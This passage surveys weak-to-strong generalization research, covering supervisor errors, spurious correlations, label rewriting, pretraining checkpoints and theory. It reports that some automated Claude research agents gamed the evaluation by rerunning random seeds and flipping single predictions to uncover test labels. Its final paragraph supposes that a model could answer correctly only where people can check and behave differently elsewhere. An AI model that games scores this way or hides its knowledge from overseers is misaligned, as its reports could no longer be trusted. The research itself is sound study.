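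Shared errors may become more common as language models improve, which is a concern when models supervise other models. Goel and colleagues compared 130 language models on difficult multiple-choice questions and found that the more accurate ones had more mistakes in common with similarly accurate models from other developers. This does not establish that better language models make more human-like mistakes, although they cite earlier work that found such a trend in image classifiers trained on more data.

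Systematic errors can also come from a supervisor's training data. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, studied features that usually accompany the right answer without determining it. For example, most photographs of cows show pasture and most photographs of camels show desert, so a model can do well by relying on the background, but it may mislabel a cow in a desert. Such exceptions form a minority group, whose share can differ between the supervisor's training data and the data it labels for the student.

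Liu and colleagues proved that, in a linear regression model, the student always improves on its supervisor when the two shares are equal and there are enough weak labels. When the shares differ, the student can fail to improve even with unlimited labels, and its gain tends to shrink with the square of the difference. The student and supervisor can both express the correct answer in this model, so a lack of capacity does not explain the failure. Experiments on image datasets supported the theory.

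Liu and colleagues then retrained the student on the examples it was most confident about, using a loss that is less sensitive to wrong labels. This improved results across 10 pairs of models when the shares differed greatly. Burns and colleagues had found no benefit from the same loss when they used it on their own tasks without selecting examples. People who supervise superhuman systems will probably face unequal shares, because they will have learned from ordinary cases and the systems' work may contain a very different mix.

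### Comparison with the untrained student

Beating a weak supervisor shows little if the strong model could already do so without weak supervision. Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2025), in *A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization*, argue that weak-to-strong training succeeds only if the student also beats the same strong model without weak supervision. PGR does not include this comparison.

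In one test, small models acting as supervisors answered questions in the voice of a pirate, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4o-mini on the answers. The supervisors' answers usually had the right style but often the wrong facts. For example, one supervisor said that John Wayne, rather than Paul Newman, played Billy the Kid in *The Left Handed Gun*. The fine-tuned models picked up the pirate voice but answered substantially less accurately than the original models, and accuracy fell further with worse supervisors. On two sets of mathematics problems, plain fine-tuning on any of three supervisors' labels failed to improve GPT-3.5-Turbo and often made it much worse.

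Somerstep and colleagues explain the damage with a linear model in which the supervisor has a consistent error that the student can express. They proved a lower limit on the student's error:

student error ≥ [1/(1 + η)]² · B_w + [η/(1 + η)]² · B_s

B_w is the supervisor's squared bias, B_s is that of the original strong model, and η sets how strongly training holds the student to its starting point. The full limit has another term, which is never negative. The student takes on all of the supervisor's bias when η is zero, and stays too close to its starting point to learn the task when η is very large. Values in between mix the two biases without removing either. This is consistent with the misfit theorem, which also doesn't guarantee a gain when the student can copy the supervisor's mistake exactly.

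Their alternative is to have the strong model rewrite the labels before training. They put several weakly labelled examples in its prompt, so that it can infer the task, and ask it to answer each remaining training question itself. They then fine-tune it on the new answers. With Llama 2 7B as the supervisor and GPT-4o-mini as the student, GPT-4o gave these scores out of 10 on questions that test truthfulness:

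| Method | Content | Pirate style |
|---|---|---|
| Rewritten labels | 7.33 | 7.99 |
| Bootstrapping through GPT-3.5-Turbo | 3.79 | 8.42 |
| Substitute for the confidence loss | 7.92 | 2.38 |

The researchers could not change the loss for OpenAI's models, so they instead trained the student on both the weak answers and its own. This preserved the facts but lost most of the style, whereas bootstrapping did the opposite. Rewritten labels also improved GPT-3.5-Turbo's mathematics, but GPT-4o-mini gained little.

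These students were chat assistants that already answered questions well, so they had less room to improve and more accuracy to lose than the models Burns and colleagues started from, which had only been pretrained. On the language tasks of Goel and colleagues, students did pass the stricter test, finishing 7.4 points above their accuracy before training. Weak labels can therefore improve a strong model, but a positive PGR alone is not evidence that they have.

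### Automated search for better methods

Anthropic's nine Claude agents achieved the largest recovery on human-preference data, a PGR of 0.97, with Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat as the supervisor and Qwen3-4B-Base as the student. The agents worked for 800 hours in total and cost about $18,000.

Several of their methods tried to identify which weak labels to distrust. One used the supervisor's confidence and the untrained student's answers to estimate how likely each label was to be wrong, then trained the student on corrected labels. It reached a PGR of 0.78. Another looked for a pattern in the student's activations that separated true from false, and gave little weight to labels that conflicted with it. It reached 0.93. *Trust Functions* takes a related approach. A neural network uses the supervisor's activations to predict which labels are correct, and the student trains only on those.

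Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the agents' unlimited access to true PGR scores effectively turned the test set into a validation set, which is used to choose among methods. Some agents exploited this access by training with many random seeds and keeping the luckiest run, or by changing a single prediction to see whether the score rose, which revealed the correct label. The 0.97 score therefore probably overstates how well the winning method would do on new data.

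The researchers applied two of the agents' methods to two other tasks, mathematics and coding, adjusting the methods' settings but not their design. The best one achieved a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, about double that of the best human-tuned method on coding. The runner-up reached 0.75 on mathematics but made coding performance worse. It relied heavily on the student's untrained answers, which were much less accurate for code.

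The trial on Claude Sonnet 4, where the improvement was within the noise, is harder to interpret. In its summary, Anthropic describes the method tested as the agents' most effective, but according to Wen and colleagues it was the one with a PGR of 0.78, so the best method may never have been tried at that scale. They found that the preferences of Sonnet's base model between the responses were too faint to correct the weak labels. They suspect they failed to elicit the model's knowledge because they only asked it to choose between A and B, without any reasoning.

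## Evidence on pretrained knowledge and superhuman ability

The trial on Claude Sonnet 4 relied on knowledge that the strong model already had, as most hopes for weak-to-strong training do. The pretraining-leakage objection concerns where such knowledge came from in the experiments that worked, and whether a superhuman model's knowledge would have the same source.

### The leakage objection

Burns and colleagues think it highly likely that their models' pretraining text included simple science questions like those in SciQ, one of their test datasets. The text may also have included examples of other tasks, either in online forums or in slightly different wording. A student model pretrained on good answers only needs the weak labels to show that it should give good answers.

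Superhuman abilities may never appear in text, so a model might acquire them through reinforcement learning instead, by trying many actions and repeating those that earn a reward. Burns and colleagues expect abilities of this kind to be harder to elicit.

The objection covers three situations that call for different evidence:

- Knowledge seen in pretraining. A model has read thousands of film reviews with star ratings, and the weak labels ask it to sort reviews into good and bad.
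- Ability learned without examples of the task. A model has seen millions of photographs but no captions or labels, and the weak labels ask it to name the objects in them.
- Ability beyond any human's. A model has learned chess by playing against itself until it judges positions better than any person, and people label the positions.

Leakage can explain success with the film reviews but not with the photographs. Labelling photographs is still within human ability, though, since people can name the objects and invented the categories. In the chess example, human labels would be least reliable in the positions where the model's judgement is most valuable. Using reinforcement learning doesn't by itself put a task in the same group as chess, since a model could also use it to reach the level of a competent programmer.

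### Prompting, image models and hard puzzles

If a model's knowledge is easy to access, a prompt should be enough to elicit it. Burns and colleagues compared fine-tuning with prompting on seven of their language tasks, using either an instruction alone or an instruction with five solved examples. Most models did poorly with either prompt, but accuracy rose steeply with size. For the largest models, prompting with five correctly labelled examples was competitive with full fine-tuning on many of the tasks.

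Prompting with five weakly labeled examples worked less well than prompting with five correctly labeled ones. For the largest students, it still matched or beat plain fine-tuning on weak labels, although fine-tuning with the confidence loss was generally better. The largest models therefore needed very little help to identify the task. Leakage would explain this, but a capable model might also work out an unfamiliar task from five examples. Burns and colleagues conjecture that leakage helps prompting more than fine-tuning, because prompts may work best on tasks that a model predicts are likely to appear in text.

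The researchers also measured how easily a linear classifier could read the right answer from a model's final internal features. A classifier trained on correct labels averaged 72% accuracy, compared with 82% for fine-tuning the whole model on correct labels. The classifier's accuracy rose to 78% when the researchers first fine-tuned the model on weak labels. Training on flawed labels had made the true answer easier to find inside the model, and the classifier was noticeably more accurate than the weakly trained student's own answers. This is good evidence of elicitation, but obtaining the extra accuracy still required correct labels.

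The 2023 paper's most direct reply to the leakage objection is an experiment on image classification. Burns and colleagues took two models that other researchers had pretrained with DINO, a method that learns visual features without labels. They kept those features fixed and trained a linear classifier on top of them, using labels that AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, had given to 40,000 ImageNet images. They tested it on another 10,000. AlexNet itself scored 56.6%.

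| Student | Accuracy with AlexNet's labels | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINO ResNet-50 | 60.7% | 63.7% | 0.58 |
| DINO ViT-B/8 | 64.2% | 74.9% | 0.42 |

Neither student was pretrained on classification labels, so copying human answers can't explain the gain. Weak labels can therefore elicit an ability that a model learned without examples of the task. They didn't elicit all of it, since the better student scored more than 10 points below its ceiling. The experiment is also small and tests a task that people do easily.

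Chess gives some idea of what happens when supervisors can handle only the easier part of a task. Burns and colleagues fine-tuned models on correct solutions to easy puzzles, with difficulty cutoffs between 800 and 1,300 on the Elo chess rating scale. The models improved on puzzles overall, often on those rated up to 1,500 or more. On puzzles rated 2,000 and above, they did about as well as before fine-tuning or slightly worse. Large language models trained on the easier examples of language tasks, by contrast, often did well on the full range. Still, the chess result is a reason not to assume that good supervision on problems people can solve will carry over to problems they can't.

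### Checkpoints from the course of pretraining

If students depend on what they learned in pretraining, stopping pretraining early should remove the gain. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* tested this using checkpoints, copies of a model saved at intervals during pretraining. The study took 154 checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B, two open language models with about 7 billion parameters each. Each checkpoint became a student of a 1-billion-parameter model from the same family. The students predicted which of two responses was more helpful or, on a second dataset, more harmless. The study used 4,000 weakly labelled examples per dataset and averaged the results over five runs.

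The earliest students, including roughly the first 15 Pythia checkpoints, failed to beat their supervisor. Later ones overtook it, and then their accuracy levelled off and fluctuated. Both families and both datasets showed a similar pattern. The early failures match a result from Charikar and colleagues, whose experiments with small networks found that a larger student lost its advantage when they cut its pretraining data.

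The researchers also looked for a property of the checkpoints that would predict success. They fitted a linear classifier to each checkpoint's features and compared its accuracy with that of the weakly trained student. Over the first 50 checkpoints, the classifier's accuracy accounted for 44% to 90% of the variation in the student's, depending on the model and dataset. The model's evaluation loss, the ordinary measure of pretraining progress, accounted for 26% to 45%. The classifier was the better predictor in three of the four comparisons and about equal in the fourth, OLMo on helpfulness. But it needs correct labels, so it can't predict success on tasks nobody can grade.

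The study gives strong evidence that pretraining matters for language models, but it doesn't show which effect of pretraining is responsible. A later checkpoint has been trained on more text of every kind, including more examples of people judging what is helpful or harmful, and it has also developed better general features. Because the two increase together, leakage and general ability predict the same curve. Both tasks also involve judgements that people make every day, so the results are not evidence about superhuman ability.

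A sharper test would remove all text about a task from pretraining and keep everything else. Another would use an ability that the student gained through reinforcement learning, without human demonstrations. To cover superhuman ability, the task would also need answers that people couldn't find themselves but could check, for example by running a program or playing out a chess position.

### A good start and an error floor

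The checkpoint study includes a theorem meant to explain the shape of these curves. In its model, each example is a point in d-dimensional space, and the correct label depends only on how far the point lies along one true direction. The supervisor and the student are also directions, and the student's error is the distance between its direction and the true one.

In a space with a large number of dimensions, d, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any target, with a correlation of around 1/√d, or 0.01 when d is 10,000. The theorem concerns functions for which training examples give very little indication of which way to move from such a start. For these functions, the researchers adapt an earlier result showing that a student with a random start makes essentially no progress when the number of examples is proportional to d, even if every label is correct.

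They represent pretraining by principal component analysis, a method that finds the direction in which unlabelled data vary most. If this direction is close enough to the true one, the student starts in a region where training pulls it towards the truth. Leaving out a term that vanishes as d grows, the squared distance after training satisfies, on average:

distance² ≤ r · D₀ + (1 − r) · D∞

D₀ is the squared distance from the edge of the region to the truth. The weight r starts at 1 and shrinks with each training step, so the limit moves from D₀ towards D∞, the error floor:

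D∞ = 7δG/μ + 2φ²/μ²

Here δ sets the step size, G the amount of random noise in each step, and μ the strength of the pull towards the truth. φ limits how far the supervisor's systematic errors can distort that pull. Smaller steps reduce the noise term but not 2φ²/μ², which is 0.02 if φ is a tenth of μ. Only a less biased supervisor or a stronger pull towards the truth can lower this part of the floor.

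The theorem's guarantee holds only if pretraining has already brought the student very close to the true direction before it trains on any labels. For three example functions, the guaranteed region extends only 0.6 to 6.1 degrees from that direction. Simulations suggest that the usable region is much wider, at about 50 degrees.

Some of those simulations are weaker evidence than they seem. In one, the supervisor's correlation with the truth was 0.5, but the successful students were already at 0.7 or 0.9 before any weak training. Another is more convincing because a student that began behind its supervisor overtook it when the learning rate was in the right range. With very long training, the students' errors gradually moved back towards the supervisor's.

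### Gains without pretraining

*On the Blessing of Pre-training* concludes that pretraining is necessary for weak-to-strong generalization, but limits this conclusion to language models because simpler systems provide counterexamples. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably* (Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) studies two-layer networks whose first layer is random and fixed, so only the second layer learns. The student has no prior knowledge, and its only advantage is having many more random features than its supervisor, yet it can still outperform the supervisor if training stops early enough.

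*Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) explains the gain with formulas for the error at every stopping time. A very wide network learns simple patterns quickly and complicated ones slowly. The small supervisor has learned an approximation of the true pattern, and many of its errors lie in more complicated patterns. The student learns the true pattern first, so stopping at that point avoids most of the supervisor's errors. If training never stops, the student ends up reproducing its supervisor.

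The same formulas limit the gain:

student error ≥ (supervisor error)²

Errors are scaled so that a model that always predicts zero has an error of 1. A supervisor with an error of 0.1 could at best produce a student with an error of 0.01, and one with an error of 0.9 could at best produce a student with an error of 0.81. Medvedev and colleagues had proved a limit of this kind, and Oliveira and Paquette showed that students can reach it, up to a constant factor, when the target is a single simple pattern. The second result relies on an approximation that closely matches simulations but has not been proved for these networks. When the supervisor is too small to learn the target at all, its error stays near 1 and the student gains almost nothing. Early stopping can clean up a signal already in the labels but can't add a missing ability.

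Regularization, which penalizes complicated solutions, can have a similar effect. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) studies ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on large weights. The best penalty for the supervisor is the variance of the noise in its training labels times the number of dimensions per training example. With a noise variance of 1, 500 dimensions and 2,000 examples, that is 0.25. A supervisor with a smaller penalty has fitted some of the noise, and a student with a suitable penalty can smooth it out. This gain needs no pretraining, but it depends on the supervisor's penalty being set too low. If that penalty is 0.25 or more in this example, a student of the same kind can never beat the supervisor.

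A student can outperform even a perfectly tuned supervisor if its penalty favours a direction close to the true one. Moniri and Hassani note that this advantage could come from a better architecture or pretraining. In their simulations, the student could outperform the supervisor when the two directions were close, but never did when they were only loosely related.

### Learning which knowledge to use

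Moniri and Hassani's remaining mechanism relies on pretraining. They give the example of holding a conversation in an unfamiliar language, which takes logical reasoning as well as vocabulary and grammar. Reasoning is hard to learn but useful for many tasks, while the vocabulary is easy to learn but specific to one language. In their model, the supervisor learns only the easy part. The student already has the hard part from pretraining and learns the easy part from the weak labels.

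The paper proves that after one training step the student's features line up with both parts. The theorem concerns features, so it does not give the student's final error. The paper also cautions that too much training on the supervisor's labels could make the student forget the hard part.

*The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Awano and Suzuki, 2026) extended this to many training steps and to a student with less precise pretrained knowledge. In the paper's model, the true reward is a sum of parts, one for each task, and each part depends on a single direction. Pretraining gives the student a small subspace that contains the target task's direction, but not the direction itself. The student generates inputs that lie almost entirely in that subspace, the supervisor scores them, and the student trains on a transformed version of the scores.

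If pretraining has given the learner a subspace of dimension s to search, the number of examples it needs grows with s^(3/2) and does not depend on the dimension of the whole input. With 10,000 input dimensions and a 100-dimensional subspace, that is on the order of 1,000 examples, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. A learner without the subspace would need at least on the order of 10,000. Elicitation here means that pretraining narrows the search to the subspace, and the learner uses the weak labels to pick one direction within it.

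The guarantee is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The theorem requires the supervisor to be close to the target direction already, and it does not show that the student gets any closer than the supervisor. The student's advantage is on the other tasks, which it knows from pretraining and mostly retains. Awano and Suzuki also proved that ordinary fine-tuning on the true reward for the target task makes the student forget similar tasks. However, the two training methods differ in their inputs and in how the labels are transformed, as well as in where the labels come from, so the comparison does not show that weak labels themselves prevent forgetting.

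Both theories assume the pretrained knowledge at issue in the leakage objection. They would apply whether that knowledge came from human text or from reinforcement learning, as long as it took the assumed form. Neither gives a reason to expect a superhuman ability to take that form.

### Elicitation and alignment

Even if weak labels can elicit superhuman knowledge, it is debatable whether weak-to-strong generalization is an alignment technique, partly because researchers use the term for the effect itself, the experiment that measures it, and the methods that strengthen it. Burns and colleagues present their setup as a way to compare many approaches to supervision, but they also describe generalization-based methods as one of those approaches.

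They contrast these methods with scalable oversight, in which people get help supervising, for example from models that criticize other models' work. On that definition the two are complementary, since scalable oversight improves the labels and these methods improve what a student learns from them. Other definitions of scalable oversight cover any way of supervising systems that people can't fully judge, which would include weak-to-strong generalization.

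Weak-to-strong generalization seems best described as an effect that an alignment technique could use. Fine-tuning a model on flawed labels is ordinary training, and hoping that it generalizes well does not make it an alignment technique. A technique would have to specify who labels which examples and how the model learns from them. The confidence loss and bootstrapping specify some of this, but not what people should label or how anyone would know that the result was right.

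A practical objection is that developers who trust the strong model could let it write the labels. For many tasks this may be the better choice, and Somerstep and colleagues got good results by having the strong model rewrite weak labels before training. But people would still have to tell the strong model what they want it to do, because it can't work that out alone. A small, trusted model might produce extra labels cheaply, but it could not decide what people want for them.

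A model may also know the right answer and not give it. The image students had no reason to withhold what they knew about photographs, and the theories leave out motives. A capable model that did have such a reason could match the labels where people could check them and behave differently elsewhere. More pretrained knowledge would not prevent this and might make it harder to detect.
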